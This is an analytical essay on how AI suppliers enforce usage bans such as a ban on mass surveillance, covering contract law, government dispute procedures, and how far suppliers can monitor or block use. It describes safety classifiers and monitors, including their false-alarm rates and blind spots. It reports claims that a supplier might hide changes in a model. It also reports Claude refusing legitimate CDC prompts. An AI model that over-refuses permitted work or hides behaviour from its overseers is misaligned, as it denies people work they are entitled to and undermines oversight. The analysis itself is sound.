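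In Wastech Services v. Greater Vancouver Sewerage and Drainage District (2021), the Supreme Court of Canada held that a party must exercise discretion in a way that is connected to the purposes for which the contract grants it. The parties cannot exclude this duty, even by calling the discretion "absolute". Wastech, a waste hauler, still lost its claim over the district's decision to send less waste to a distant disposal site. The district wanted to run an efficient system and preserve space at that site, and the contract gave it discretion for those purposes. It did not have to put Wastech's profits ahead of its own aims.

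If a contract allows a supplier to suspend customers to prevent misuse, the Canadian test would forbid the supplier from suspending a customer to force it to pay more. The test is less helpful when the contract states no purpose for the power, or one as broad as "national security".

### When the US government is a party

Federal courts hold the US government to a duty of good faith under its contracts. The main modern case is *Metcalf Construction v. United States* (2014). Metcalf had agreed to design and build housing for the Navy at a Marine base in Hawaii. The soil was more prone to swelling than the Navy's report had suggested and was contaminated with a pesticide. The company spent over $25 million more than the Navy paid it and alleged that Navy officials had obstructed the work.

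The trial court rejected the bad-faith claim because Metcalf had not shown that the Navy specifically set out to take away the benefits of the contract. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for most federal contract claims, found this test too strict. Even without targeting a contractor, the government can breach its duty of good faith by interfering with the contractor's work or destroying its reasonable expectations about what it would get from the deal. However, the court repeated that the duty cannot contradict the contract's terms or enlarge what the parties promised. A supplier that accepted an any-lawful-use clause could not use *Metcalf* to add a ban on lawful surveillance.

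A contractor who accuses government officials of actual dishonesty must overcome the courts' presumption that officials act in good faith. In *Am-Pro Protective Agency v. United States* (2002), the Federal Circuit required clear and convincing evidence to do so, a heavier burden than in most civil cases, where a party need only show that its version is more likely than not to be true.

Judges generally do not defer to an agency's reading of its own contract. They treat the contract's meaning as a question of law and decide it themselves. Courts have sometimes deferred to regulators such as the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission on contracts between companies those regulators supervise, but a regulator in that role is more neutral than an agency that is a party to the contract and has an interest in how it is read.

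The government has tried to use contract terms to avoid limits on its discretion. In *United States v. Wunderlich* (1951), the Supreme Court enforced a clause that made a department head's decision final unless it was fraudulent. Congress responded in 1954 by forbidding clauses that make an official's decision final on a question of law. For ordinary procurement contracts, the Contract Disputes Act of 1978 now lets a contractor have a judge decide the matter afresh. Agreements made under "other transaction" authority can follow different procedures.

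An agency can still bargain for discretion over matters of judgment. In *Burnside-Ott Aviation Training Center v. Dalton* (1997), a Navy contract let an official decide how large a bonus the contractor had earned. The Federal Circuit would review only whether the official had acted arbitrarily or capriciously. If a usage restriction bans "uses that the Department determines to be inappropriate surveillance", the Pentagon can therefore argue that the parties agreed to leave that judgment to an official.

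### A suspension for "surveillance" under three wordings

A consultancy buys phone location records and uses a supplier's model to analyse them for shopping centres. The records contain no names, but the model tracks each phone from shop to shop for six months and sorts the owners into types of shopper. The supplier's monitoring flags the work as surveillance, which the contract forbids but does not define. The supplier suspends the account. The consultancy loses a $2 million client and sues the supplier.

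The clause on suspension could have one of three wordings:

- **Silent:** the supplier may suspend the customer "if the customer uses the service for surveillance".
- **Reasonable judgment:** it may do so "if, in the supplier's reasonable judgment, the customer has used the service for surveillance".
- **Sole discretion:** it may do so "if the supplier determines, in its sole discretion, that the customer has used the service for surveillance".

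Under the silent wording, the consultancy must prove that the supplier cut it off and that this caused the loss. The supplier then usually has to justify the cutoff by proving that the work really was surveillance. The court decides this independently, using the ordinary rules for ambiguous words. Travers Smith describes an English case in which a currency trading firm could cancel trades if a customer had engaged in abusive trading. The judge held that abusive trading either had occurred or had not, and that the court should decide which. If the supplier was honestly mistaken about the consultancy's work, it has still broken the contract and may owe the $2 million, unless another clause limits its liability.

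Under a "reasonable judgment" clause, the supplier can win even if its conclusion was wrong. The consultancy would normally have to show that no reasonable supplier would have reached that conclusion from what this supplier knew at the time. It might prove that the supplier had misread a log, or that one phone call would have cleared up the mistake. The supplier would show that the model had followed individual phones for months, and perhaps that other suppliers treat such work as surveillance. The supplier would probably win on these facts, because reasonable people can disagree about whether following an unnamed phone is surveillance.

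Under "sole discretion", the consultancy has to challenge the supplier's honesty or the way it made the decision. Evidence that the supplier wanted the shopping centres as its own clients would support a claim of bad faith. If the contract promised a review and nobody read the consultancy's explanation, *Dalton* would help, though a New York court might only order the supplier to conduct a proper review. In California, the supplier would cite *Third Story* and argue that the duty of good faith does not limit discretion the contract expressly grants. The consultancy would cite *Locke* in reply and argue that the supplier had a power to judge the consultancy's work and could not reject that work without considering it.

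A supplier has more freedom if its right to suspend service doesn't depend on a finding of surveillance. New York exempts a right to end the contract in one's sole discretion from these limits, and English judges treat similar rights as absolute. Justice Epstein also cites a California case in which a company could end an agreement "at any time and for any reason" on 30 days' notice, and the court refused to require good cause. But few customers would build a business on a model that the supplier could withdraw so freely.

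Now suppose the customer holds the discretion. The contract forbids surveillance but lets the consultancy decide whether its work falls under the ban. The consultancy decides that the work is market research and carries on, and the supplier sues for breach.

| Wording | Supplier suspended the customer | Customer carried on |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | The supplier must prove that the work was surveillance | The supplier must prove that the work was surveillance |
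| Reasonable judgment | The customer must prove that the supplier's view was unreasonable | The supplier must prove that the customer's view was unreasonable |
| Sole discretion | The customer must prove bad faith or an arbitrary decision | The supplier must prove bad faith or an arbitrary decision |

If the clause doesn't say who decides, the supplier has to prove the same thing in both situations. With either of the other wordings, the party without the discretion has to show what was wrong with the other party's decision. This is harder for a supplier than for a customer. The consultancy knows what it did with the model and can explain it to the court, but the supplier may have seen only a few flagged prompts and would need internal records from the consultancy to show why the consultancy called the work market research. If the customer were the Pentagon, those records might also be secret.

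Giving the customer sole discretion also raises the problem of illusory promises again. A court in New York or Delaware could still require the customer to decide in good faith. California law is less certain, because *Third Story* allows courts to add this duty mainly when a contract would otherwise be unenforceable, and the customer's payments already make this one enforceable. Whichever law applies, the supplier's best evidence would be an internal message in which the customer admitted that the work was surveillance but decided to call it something else.

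## Where a dispute goes and what the winner gets

A supplier with good evidence of a breach still needs to take it to someone who can act on it. Suppose a contract forbids "surveillance", and an agency uses the supplier's model to map the movements of two million Americans from purchased location records. The supplier says this breaks the ban, and the agency says it only analysed data. The type of contract determines who hears the dispute and whether the supplier may cut off the agency in the meantime. It also determines whether the winner gets money, an order to stop, or only a ruling on what "surveillance" means.

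### The claims process for ordinary procurement contracts

The US government makes most of its purchases under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which supplies standard contract clauses. Disputes under these contracts follow the Contract Disputes Act. The supplier first sends a written claim to the contracting officer, who handles the contract for the agency. Under the standard disputes clause, reproduced in FindLaw's *Disputes* (2014), a claim can ask for a stated sum of money, an interpretation of the contract, or other relief. For example, the supplier could demand $5 million, or only a ruling that the ban covers purchased data. If it asks for more than $100,000, it must certify that the claim is honest and the amount accurate.

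| Step | Who decides | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The contracting officer | The supplier has six years to file, and the officer normally has 60 days to answer |
| Appeal to a board | For Pentagon contracts, usually the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals | 90 days after the supplier receives the officer's decision |
| Lawsuit instead of a board appeal | The US Court of Federal Claims | 12 months after the supplier receives the officer's decision |
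| Further appeal | The Federal Circuit | 120 days after a board's decision, or 60 days after the court's judgment |

The six years run from when the supplier knew, or should have known, the facts behind its claim, which helps the supplier if the agency kept the project secret. For a claim over $100,000, the officer may use the 60 days to set a later date for the decision. If the officer misses the deadline, the supplier may treat that as a refusal and take the dispute to the next stage, according to *FAR Overhaul*, the government's rewritten text of FAR Part 33.

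If the supplier files on 1 March, the officer's 60 days end on 30 April. If it receives a refusal that day, it has until 29 July to appeal to the board, or until 30 April of the next year to sue. None of these dates limits how long the board or the court may take.

The contracting officer works for the agency accused of the breach. The supplier may therefore not get an independent decision until the dispute reaches the board or the court, and by then the agency could have finished its map.

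The usual remedy is money, as Tillipman notes, but the supplier's loss from this kind of breach is hard to value. The agency has paid its bills, and a forbidden search does not damage the model. The supplier might claim profits lost when other customers left in protest, if it can prove them with reasonable certainty. It might also claim the fee it would have charged for permission, though that is awkward for a company that says it would not have given permission at any price.

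A ruling on the meaning of the ban may be worth more than damages. In *Alliant Techsystems v. United States* (1999), the Federal Circuit confirmed that the Court of Federal Claims can decide claims that do not ask for money. That court may consider whether the dispute is live, whether a ruling would settle it, and whether a later award of money would be enough. Such a ruling would not order the agency to stop, as an injunction could, but an agency that kept mapping people's movements after losing on this point would be knowingly breaking its contract.

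Federal district courts can issue injunctions against the government, but they generally cannot hear contract claims against it. Anthropic could challenge its supply chain designation in district court because, as MeriTalk reports, its claims rested on the First Amendment, due process and administrative law.

### The duty to keep working

Under the Disputes clause, the supplier must "proceed diligently with performance" until the dispute is over, rather than suspend the agency's access, and must comply with the contracting officer's decision. If the officer decides that the ban allows the mapping project, the supplier has to keep the model running for it. Cohen Seglias' *Duty to Diligently Proceed with Performance* explains that a refusal generally counts as abandoning or repudiating the contract. The agency can then end the contract for default and charge the supplier the extra cost of a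 replacement. The same duty applies when the government buys commercial products, according to Mondaq's *The Duty to Perform During Disputes*.

The basic version of the clause requires the supplier to keep working only during disputes "arising under" the contract, which the FAR defines as disputes that another clause can resolve. If a contract bans surveillance but does not state what happens after a breach, the supplier's claim only "relates to" the contract, and the supplier could argue that the clause does not stop it from suspending work.

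A variant called Alternate I closes the gap by covering both kinds of dispute. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 33* (2026) tells contracting officers to use Alternate I for aircraft, missiles and several other kinds of equipment, and whenever they determine that continued performance is vital to national security. Officers would probably make that determination for most classified AI work. A rule proposed in June would put the broader duty into the standard clause, according to Hogan Lovells' *FAR council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* (2026).

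The FAR's numbering is changing. The Disputes clause is still 52.233-1, as SmallGovCon's *FAR 2.0 Update* confirms, but the section on continued performance has moved from 33.213 to 33.205-7. The Pentagon has used the rewritten Part 33 since 1 February 2026. *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, reports that all clause numbers may later begin with 52.4 instead of 52.2. The formal rulemaking is unfinished, and Wiley's *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026) lists a last set of proposed rules still to come.

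Civilian agencies often add a clause that is even stricter with suppliers. Under GSA's *Commercial Supplier Agreements–Unenforceable Clauses* (2018), a supplier may not suspend or end the government's rights on its own unless the government contract allows it. A supplier that believes the agency has broken the agreement must pursue its rights under the Contract Disputes Act "while continuing performance". The clause also deletes any term that chooses a state's law or a different forum, and it permits injunctions against the government only where a statute explicitly provides for them. The Environmental Protection Agency uses the same wording in its *Commercial supplier agreements—unenforceable clauses* (2021).

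A private company and a federal agency can therefore agree to the same published usage policy but face very different enforcement. A supplier that suspects the company of surveillance can suspend its account the same day, but if it suspects the agency, it generally has to file a claim and keep serving the agency.

An arbitrator with a security clearance could resolve a dispute faster, but the parties cannot simply agree to use one. The FAR allows binding arbitration only as the agency's guidelines specify, and the arbitration agreement must set a maximum award.

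### What an other transaction agreement leaves open

The Contract Disputes Act does not apply to other transaction agreements, the type Anthropic signed with the Pentagon in July 2025. Tillipman cites the Pentagon's guide for this. The parties may copy the Act's procedure into their agreement, write a different one, or specify none.

A clause could send the dispute to the two project managers and then to a senior Pentagon official whose decision is final, so the customer, the Pentagon, would decide its own case. The supplier could probably still sue for money in the Court of Federal Claims under the Tucker Act, which covers claims on contracts with the United States, but the agreement might limit what the court could review.

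The freedom to negotiate can also help the supplier. An agreement could require the agency to pause a disputed use for ten days while a security-cleared arbitrator decides, unless a named official certifies that lives are at risk. That would pause the mapping project without interfering with the defence of a base under drone attack. The supplier would struggle to get a similar term in an ordinary procurement contract.

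If the agreement has no rule about working during a dispute, general contract law lets a party suspend its work after the other commits a material breach, meaning one serious enough to deprive the first party of much of what it bargained for. A supplier that suspends work over a minor breach is itself in breach. The supplier could argue that any violation of a ban on mass surveillance is material because it would not have signed without the ban, but it would be safer to state in the contract that any violation is material.

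### Whether OpenAI could terminate

In its announcement of the Pentagon deal, OpenAI said it could terminate the contract if the government violated the terms, "as with any contract". But not every contract gives a supplier that right. Under an ordinary procurement contract, the government may end the deal whenever it wants, while the supplier has no matching right and must normally keep working through a dispute. Courts and boards have excused contractors who stopped after a very serious breach, such as a failure to pay that left them unable to continue. A dispute over the meaning of "surveillance" is much less likely to excuse a supplier that stops work.

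OpenAI's statement could be correct if the company has an other transaction agreement or negotiated a special termination clause. OpenAI had not named the type of contract when Tillipman wrote in March. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*, also by Tillipman, points out that the right to terminate depends on undisclosed terms about notice, disputes and cure. A cure period gives the party that broke the contract time to fix the breach. If the Pentagon had 30 days to cure and finished mapping the two million people in ten days, it could stop, declare the breach cured and keep the contract.

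Even an unlimited right to terminate would come too late for the people on the map. Tillipman makes this point and adds that termination withdraws the technology entirely. Because termination would also end harmless work such as translation or planning deliveries, a supplier may hesitate to terminate over one ambiguous project, and the customer can guess this. The threat is more serious if the customer depends on the model and cannot replace it quickly. A right to suspend a single project would be easier to use, so the threat to use it would be more believable.

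OpenAI runs the models in the cloud, so it has the technical ability to cut off access. But if its contract contains Alternate I, doing so during a dispute could itself be a breach.

### When the evidence is secret

OpenAI's agreement covers classified work, so claims in a dispute over it could be hard to prove. The government can invoke the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out of court if releasing it would endanger national security. The head of the department concerned must formally claim the privilege.

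The leading contract case on the privilege is *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), about the A-12 stealth aircraft. The Navy hired General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas to develop it in 1988, then ended the contract for default in January 1991 because the work was late. The government wanted about $1.35 billion of its payments back. The companies said the government had caused the delay by not sharing what it already knew about stealth technology, but they could not prove this without revealing military secrets.

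The Supreme Court unanimously held that when secrecy blocks a contractor's plausible defence, a court should leave the parties where they stood on the day they filed suit. So the government could not recover its payments, and the companies could not collect damages. The Court reasoned that both sides must have accepted this risk when they signed a contract for secret work. The parties settled in 2014, 23 years after the Navy had ended the contract.

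Secrecy tends to help whichever side has already acted. A supplier that sues over the mapping project has to prove what the analysts asked the model to do. If the privilege covers the prompts, the supplier will probably lose for lack of evidence, and the mapping can continue. If the supplier has instead cut off access and the Pentagon demands the cost of a replacement, the supplier will answer that the Pentagon broke the ban first. If secrecy blocks that defence, *General Dynamics* suggests that the Pentagon can't collect either, so the supplier pays nothing and access stays cut off.

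Not every dispute involving classified information ends this way. The Court was writing about a defence that could not be decided because of secrets. In other cases, judges can often examine classified papers in private or rule on the unclassified facts. A court may be able to decide what "surveillance" means without any secrets if both sides agree on a general description of the project.

### A supplier behind an integrator

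When an agency uses a model through an integrator's platform, the supplier may have no contract with the agency. The supplier would then lack privity, the direct relationship that normally allows one party to a contract to sue another.

In 2015, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) bought Avue Technologies' AI-enabled personnel software through a reseller, Carahsoft. Fenwick's *The Power of Procurement Contracts* recounts that the purchase was subject to Avue's own licence terms, and that Avue accused FDA employees of violating them by downloading the software. According to LexBlog, Avue sought $41 million directly from the government. A board of contract appeals dismissed the case in January 2022 because it found no procurement contract between Avue and the government.

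The Federal Circuit revived the case in March 2024. Judge Stark (2024), in *Avue Technologies Corporation v. HHS*, held that a non-frivolous allegation of such a contract was enough to get a hearing. The ruling did not establish that the contract existed. When the case returned, the board again dismissed Avue's appeals for lack of privity, as Whitcomb Law's *Avue v. HHS* explains. The board accepted that the licence was part of the reseller's contract, but this did not give Avue a claim of its own.

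Anthropic was in a similar position, since its partners were the ones who had agreed to its Pentagon policy. Tillipman notes that the military used Claude on classified networks through a system made by the contractor Palantir. If Pentagon staff had broken the surveillance ban, Anthropic might have had a claim against a partner that had promised that its users would comply. It could also have asked the partner to bring a claim against the government on its behalf, but few partners would want to accuse their largest customer of illegal or forbidden surveillance to help a supplier.

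A supplier can reduce the problem before it sells by requiring the integrator to copy the ban into its contract with the agency and to state there that the supplier may enforce it. Courts let outsiders enforce a government contract only when the contract clearly shows an intent to benefit them directly, so a vague reference to the supplier's policy would not be enough.

Copyright owners can avoid the privity problem by suing the government for infringement, which doesn't require a contract with it. But they can recover only money, and the award may be less than they hoped. The Navy bought 38 licences for 3D software made by Bitmanagement, a German company, through a reseller and installed it on hundreds of thousands of computers. Bitmanagement won in the Federal Circuit in 2021, and the trial court then awarded it $154,400, based on how many people had probably used the program.

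### Suspension, arbitration and liability caps in commercial contracts

A supplier is in a much stronger position when the customer is private. In the earlier example, the supplier suspended the account of the consultancy that tracked phones through shopping centres, and the consultancy had to decide whether a lawsuit was worth the trouble.

Many commercial contracts send disputes to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides instead of a judge. This is usually quicker than a lawsuit. US courts will overturn an arbitrator's decision only on narrow grounds, such as corruption or exceeding the powers the contract gave. They will not overturn it just because the arbitrator misread a word like "surveillance". The decision is also usually private, so the next customer can't use it to learn what the word covers.

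The consultancy's bigger problem is likely to be a liability cap, a clause that limits what one party can recover from the other. A common version limits damages to the fees the customer paid in the past year. If the consultancy paid $60,000, it can recover at most $60,000 of the $2 million it lost, even if the supplier suspended it wrongly. Many contracts also exclude lost profits. California law does not let a party cap its liability for wilful injury, but this rule generally does not cover a plain breach of contract.

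A cap that protects both sides can weaken the ban too. If the consultancy would owe at most $60,000 for knowingly breaking the surveillance clause, it may treat that as a cost of a profitable project. Suppliers often exclude breaches of usage restrictions from the customer's cap for this reason. In *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (2026), Newman and Sawicki warn more generally that AI companies can use such terms to opt out of existing legal rules, and that very few users read them.

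The supplier needs an injunction mainly when it cannot stop the use without a court, as when the customer runs the model on its own machines. A judge will normally ask whether money could repair the harm, whether the order would hurt the customer more than it helps the supplier, and whether it would serve the public interest. A forbidden search is hard to price, which helps the supplier here because it suggests that money would not repair the harm. In an urgent case, a court can issue a temporary order within days. Contracts that require arbitration often still allow the supplier to ask a court for such an order.

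### Whether AI terms of use are enforceable at all

The supplier and the consultancy at least have a contract that both accepted. Many other users just visit a website or download a model, and Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that the terms attached to these uses may be much weaker than they look. When they wrote, AI developers had suspended some accounts, but none had gone to court for damages or an injunction, even though violations were common. For example, licences for the image generator Stable Diffusion contain terms that would rule out fake sexual images of real people, but many users make them anyway. The San Francisco city attorney, rather than any developer, sued operators of websites that misuse such models.

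Henderson and Lemley think the main reason is that AI companies may own very little of what they try to control. A model's weights, the numbers it uses to turn an input into an output, may be too functional for copyright to protect. The company probably has no copyright in the outputs either. If there is no copyright, a user who goes beyond the licence may not be infringing anything, so the company has to rely on contract law.

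Contract terms bind only people who had reasonable notice of them and agreed to them. Notice is easy to give on a login page but often missing when someone uploads a copy of a model elsewhere. If a customer posts a model's outputs online, a stranger who collects them isn't bound by the supplier's terms because the stranger never agreed to them.

A less obvious problem is preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. The Copyright Act overrides state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright, and courts disagree about whether this includes rights under a contract. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court in Chicago said that rights under an ordinary two-party contract are not equivalent to copyright because they depend on agreement. The appeals court in New York took the opposite approach when Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, sued Google for copying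 its transcriptions. Genius did not own the lyrics, but its terms forbade copying the transcriptions. The court rejected the claim because Genius was using a contract to control copying, which copyright law governs.

Henderson and Lemley expect terms against building competing models to fare worst, partly because antitrust law may also block them. They concede that some narrow terms on responsible use, such as a ban on surveillance, are more likely to survive. A surveillance ban restricts what customers do to other people, not whether they copy the supplier's work, so it has little in common with the claim that Genius lost.

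Courts that follow *ProCD* would almost never let copyright defeat a contract. A supplier that runs its model in the cloud can also avoid much of the argument, because it does not need a copyright to close an account. Henderson and Lemley accept that a company can generally refuse access to its service. In *Putting GenAI on Notice*, Atkinson (2025) covers the reverse case, where AI companies collect data from websites whose terms forbid it. He also finds that enforcement is loose, because it is not always clear when the terms bind anyone.

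The argument is weaker against the Pentagon agreements. Both sides negotiated those, so the customer clearly agreed to them. Federal law governs contracts with the US government, while the preemption rule in dispute concerns rights under state law. The Pentagon's procedural advantages are a bigger obstacle for a supplier than any doubt about whether a contract exists.

The criticism is most serious for models that anyone can download. California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to make their licensees keep a feature that marks content as AI-generated. If a provider learns that a licensee has disabled the feature, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. But revoking a licence does not delete the model from the licensee's computer, and someone who got a copy from a third party may never have had a licence to revoke. Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislators ban harmful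 uses directly, because a statute also binds people who never agreed to the supplier's terms.

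## Whether the supplier can see or block a forbidden use

A supplier can use the remedies in its contract only if it knows about a breach. If an agency uses a model to map the movements of two million Americans and the supplier never finds out, nobody files a claim, however clearly the contract bans surveillance. A supplier that does find out still needs a way to stop the use, such as a filter that blocks the request or the ability to close the account.

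A supplier may be able to see a forbidden use or block it, but not both. A cloud company can close a customer's account without knowing what the customer stores there. A supplier may learn a great deal about a breach from a newspaper, but it cannot switch off a model that runs on the customer's own machines.

### What Anthropic could see

In its summary judgment order of 27 August 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the following facts about Claude's safeguards as undisputed. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, instead has only a limited monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic has no access to the scores, and the monitor cannot block a request or change how the model behaves.

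Once Anthropic hands the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, it cannot read the prompts or change the model, so its two bans were purely contractual. To update Claude, it would have to train a replacement rather than patch it like ordinary software, and the Pentagon would decide whether to use the replacement.

If Pentagon staff had given Claude Gov the location records, the monitor might have recorded a high score, but Anthropic would have had to learn of the project from someone else. The executive who questioned Claude's role in a military operation did so with a software vendor that supports such operations, which suggests that Anthropic heard about some uses through business contacts.

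The court's facts contradict two claims thezvi made in March, partly from private sources, that credited Anthropic with much more control. The claims were that Claude Gov had external classifiers (programs that sort requests into acceptable and suspect ones) that could refuse a request outright, and that Anthropic's engineers could monitor queries. The court's facts come largely from declarations by Anthropic's executives, who had a reason to play down the company's control because the government was calling it a potential saboteur. But the government had good reason to challenge those declarations and did not, so they are the better evidence.

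The Pentagon at first claimed that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of an operation. Under Secretary Michael gave this warning in a memo of 2 March, and on 17 March he told the court that the company's leaders were reasonably likely to do so. He dropped the claim in his next declaration, a week later. The government then argued that Anthropic might hide changes in a future model before delivering it, but offered no evidence that the Pentagon's own tests would miss them. Anthropic's lack of access was a good defence against the charge of sabotage, but it also meant that the company could not police its own ban.

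### OpenAI's cloud deployment

OpenAI says it has the technical means that Anthropic lacked. It runs the models in the cloud, with classifiers that it operates and can update, and says this lets it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed". Engineers with security clearances help the government use the system, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop". OpenAI also says it will not supply models without safety training or install its models on "edge devices", such as a computer aboard a drone.

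All of this comes from OpenAI's announcement, and nobody outside the deal has published a check of how the safety layer works. In an internal memo that the District Court quotes from a press report, Amodei called the layer "safety theater", though he was writing about a rival that had just taken his company's customer.

OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device, so a cloud-only deployment rules them out. This argument holds for a drone that must keep working without a connection, but it is less convincing for a weapon with a reliable network link, since a model in a data centre could choose the target and send that choice to the weapon. According to thezvi, Anthropic thought the cloud-only term made no difference because any such use would run in the cloud anyway.

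Cloud deployment is more useful against surveillance, because every request passes through equipment that OpenAI runs. If an analyst uploaded the location records, a classifier could probably detect that someone was mapping people's movements. It would be less reliable at determining whether the contract forbade this, because the records may not show whether the people are Americans or whether a court approved the search. In the hiring example, a filter can likewise detect several hundred rejections, but not whether anyone read the applications.

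Forbidden requests are also likely to be rare, so even an accurate classifier would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an agency sends a million requests and 100 of them break the contract. A classifier that catches 99 per cent of the forbidden requests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others would find 99 breaches and raise 9,999 false alarms, so only about one flag in a hundred would be a real breach. Blocking every flagged request would stop a lot of permitted work, so people have to examine the flags.

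That makes the cleared staff an important part of OpenAI's arrangement, but the announcement does not state how many there are, which requests they may read or whom they may tell. An engineer who noticed a breach in a secret project might not be allowed to describe it to an executive who lacks the right clearance.

### Whether OpenAI may refuse a lawful request

The published clauses do not mention refusals, so it is unclear what OpenAI may do when a request is lawful but crosses one of its red lines. OpenAI claims "full discretion" over its safety stack, but only in the text around the clauses.

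Altman gave employees a stronger assurance at a meeting. He told them that if the model refused a task, the government would not force OpenAI to make it comply, according to Fortune (2026), which relied on a person at the meeting and a written summary of it. Officials may have promised this, but a promise made in negotiations may not bind the Pentagon if the signed contract leaves it out, and Altman spoke a few hours before he announced the agreement.

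Other evidence suggests a narrower right. In Axios' *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models* (2026), a source said that the restrictions reflected existing law and Pentagon policy and that nobody intended to invent new legal standards. If so, "full discretion" could mean that OpenAI chooses how its filters work, while the law determines what they may block. According to thezvi, both sides in the Anthropic talks cared so much about the any-lawful-use clause because they believed it would make it illegal to build a safety stack that deliberately refused lawful and otherwise safe requests. He did not endorse that legal view and acknowledged that the relevant wording in OpenAI's contract was unknown.

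The amendment of 2 March strengthens OpenAI's position on purchased data. If the ban covers mapping people's movements from bought records, a filter that blocks such mapping enforces the contract. OpenAI has no similar text to justify blocking use in a weapon that no existing rule requires a human to control. Fortune (2026) reported that outside analysts and some OpenAI staff wanted independent lawyers to read the full contract and share their analysis with concerned employees, which would be the simplest way to settle the point.

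### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft's dealings with Israel's defence ministry show how a supplier can act on a breach it cannot observe directly. The ministry was a commercial customer under the same acceptable use policy as any other, and Microsoft's standard terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians.

Microsoft (2025) reported in May that a first review had found no evidence that the ministry had broken the company's terms. The company had examined documents and interviewed dozens of employees, with help from an outside firm. It said it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did in clouds run by other companies.

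On 6 August, Davies and Abraham (2025) reported for The Guardian, in *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population*, that Israel's military surveillance agency, Unit 8200, had a separate area of Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure. They wrote that the unit used it in a system that collected millions of Palestinians' phone calls each day. Microsoft opened a second review within nine days and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct it.

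The investigators never opened the ministry's files, because Microsoft had promised its customers privacy. They worked from Microsoft's business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and staff messages. These showed that the ministry was using Azure storage in the Netherlands and Microsoft's AI services, which supported parts of the newspaper's account.

On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled certain subscriptions belonging to a unit of the ministry, including cloud storage and AI services. He thanked The Guardian, whose sources "had information we could not access". Davies and Abraham (2025) reported in *Microsoft terminates Israeli military's access to technology* that Microsoft had told Israeli officials that Unit 8200 had violated the company's terms of service. Smith did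 not say outright in his message that there had been a violation.

Microsoft acted on quite a low standard of proof, relying on storage records and a newspaper report without establishing what was in the files. According to its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, Microsoft gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had complied with the terms. A supplier bound by the US government's standard Disputes clause would have had to keep the service running while pursuing a claim.

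The cut-off came late and had a limited effect. The system had reportedly been storing calls since 2022, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026). The article also cites reports that the data seemed to have left the country after the newspaper published its investigation, and that the unit planned to move it to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft continued to sell the ministry other services. Since nobody examined the recordings, Microsoft's review did not establish what the unit had stored or how it had used the data.

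Some of the missing information may have been inside Microsoft. The Decoder cites a report in the Israeli newspaper Globes that the company investigated whether its Israeli branch had been open enough with headquarters about the ministry's use of its systems. Microsoft has since promised stricter reviews before signing national security contracts and has set up a channel for employees to report concerns anonymously. It is also examining how it oversees security clearances in some countries outside the United States. This matters for OpenAI's arrangement too, because cleared staff can help a supplier detect a breach only if they can report it.

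### Bans in open-weight licences

A developer that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download usually has even less information than Anthropic had. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, as of 11 January 2026. Only 106 (21.2 per cent) came with an acceptable use policy.

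Of the models, 61.4 per cent had permissive open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 or MIT. These licences give users broad rights to use, change and redistribute a model for any purpose. The Open Source Initiative does not approve licences that exclude particular fields of activity. If a developer releases a model under Apache 2.0 and separately bans its use for surveillance, a user can reply that the licence permits surveillance.

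Alibaba has published a usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2 per cent of the sample and were mostly under Apache 2.0. But neither the licences nor the model cards (the descriptions that accompany the models) mention the policy, so many users may never learn that it exists. Meta avoids a conflict between licence and policy by making its usage policy part of the Llama licence.

Developers who release models for download cannot always tell who is breaking the licence, even if it is well drafted. Chae and colleagues write that these developers "often lack practical mechanisms to monitor, detect, or remediate" what others do with their models. A downloaded model need not send its prompts back to the developer, and the developer may not know who has a copy. Before release, the developer can train the model to refuse some requests, but it cannot update copies people have already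 downloaded.

Anthropic likewise could not observe or change a deployed Claude Gov model. But the Pentagon was a known customer that would probably want the next version, so Anthropic could respond to a breach by withholding it. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model may need nothing more from the developer. Chae and colleagues propose standard usage policies and licences written specially for open-weight models. Clearer terms would help a developer act against a violator it had already identified, but the developer would still depend on journalists, researchers or victims to find violators.

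| Arrangement | What the supplier can see | What the supplier can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Gov on Pentagon systems | Neither the prompts nor their risk scores | Nothing already deployed, though it can withhold a new model |
| OpenAI's Pentagon deployment, by its own account | Requests that pass through its classifiers or reach its cleared staff | Requests its filters block, though its right to block lawful ones is unclear |
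| Microsoft's cloud services for the Israeli ministry | Business records such as storage use, but not content, under its privacy rules | The customer's subscriptions |
| A downloaded open-weight model | Whatever users or outsiders reveal | Nothing directly |

### The objection that suppliers become censors

Critics of technical control object that it makes a private company an unaccountable censor. A filter applies the supplier's reading of a ban before the customer can dispute it, and the customer may not know which rule it has supposedly broken. Chae and colleagues note similar criticism of usage policies, which private developers write on their own. Filters also block legitimate work, as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found when Claude refused some of its prompts. In a military emergency, a mistaken refusal could lead to deaths.

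Governments have opposed such refusals. Google reportedly has to help adjust its filters when the Pentagon asks, and a draft federal rule would bar refusals based on a supplier's own policies.

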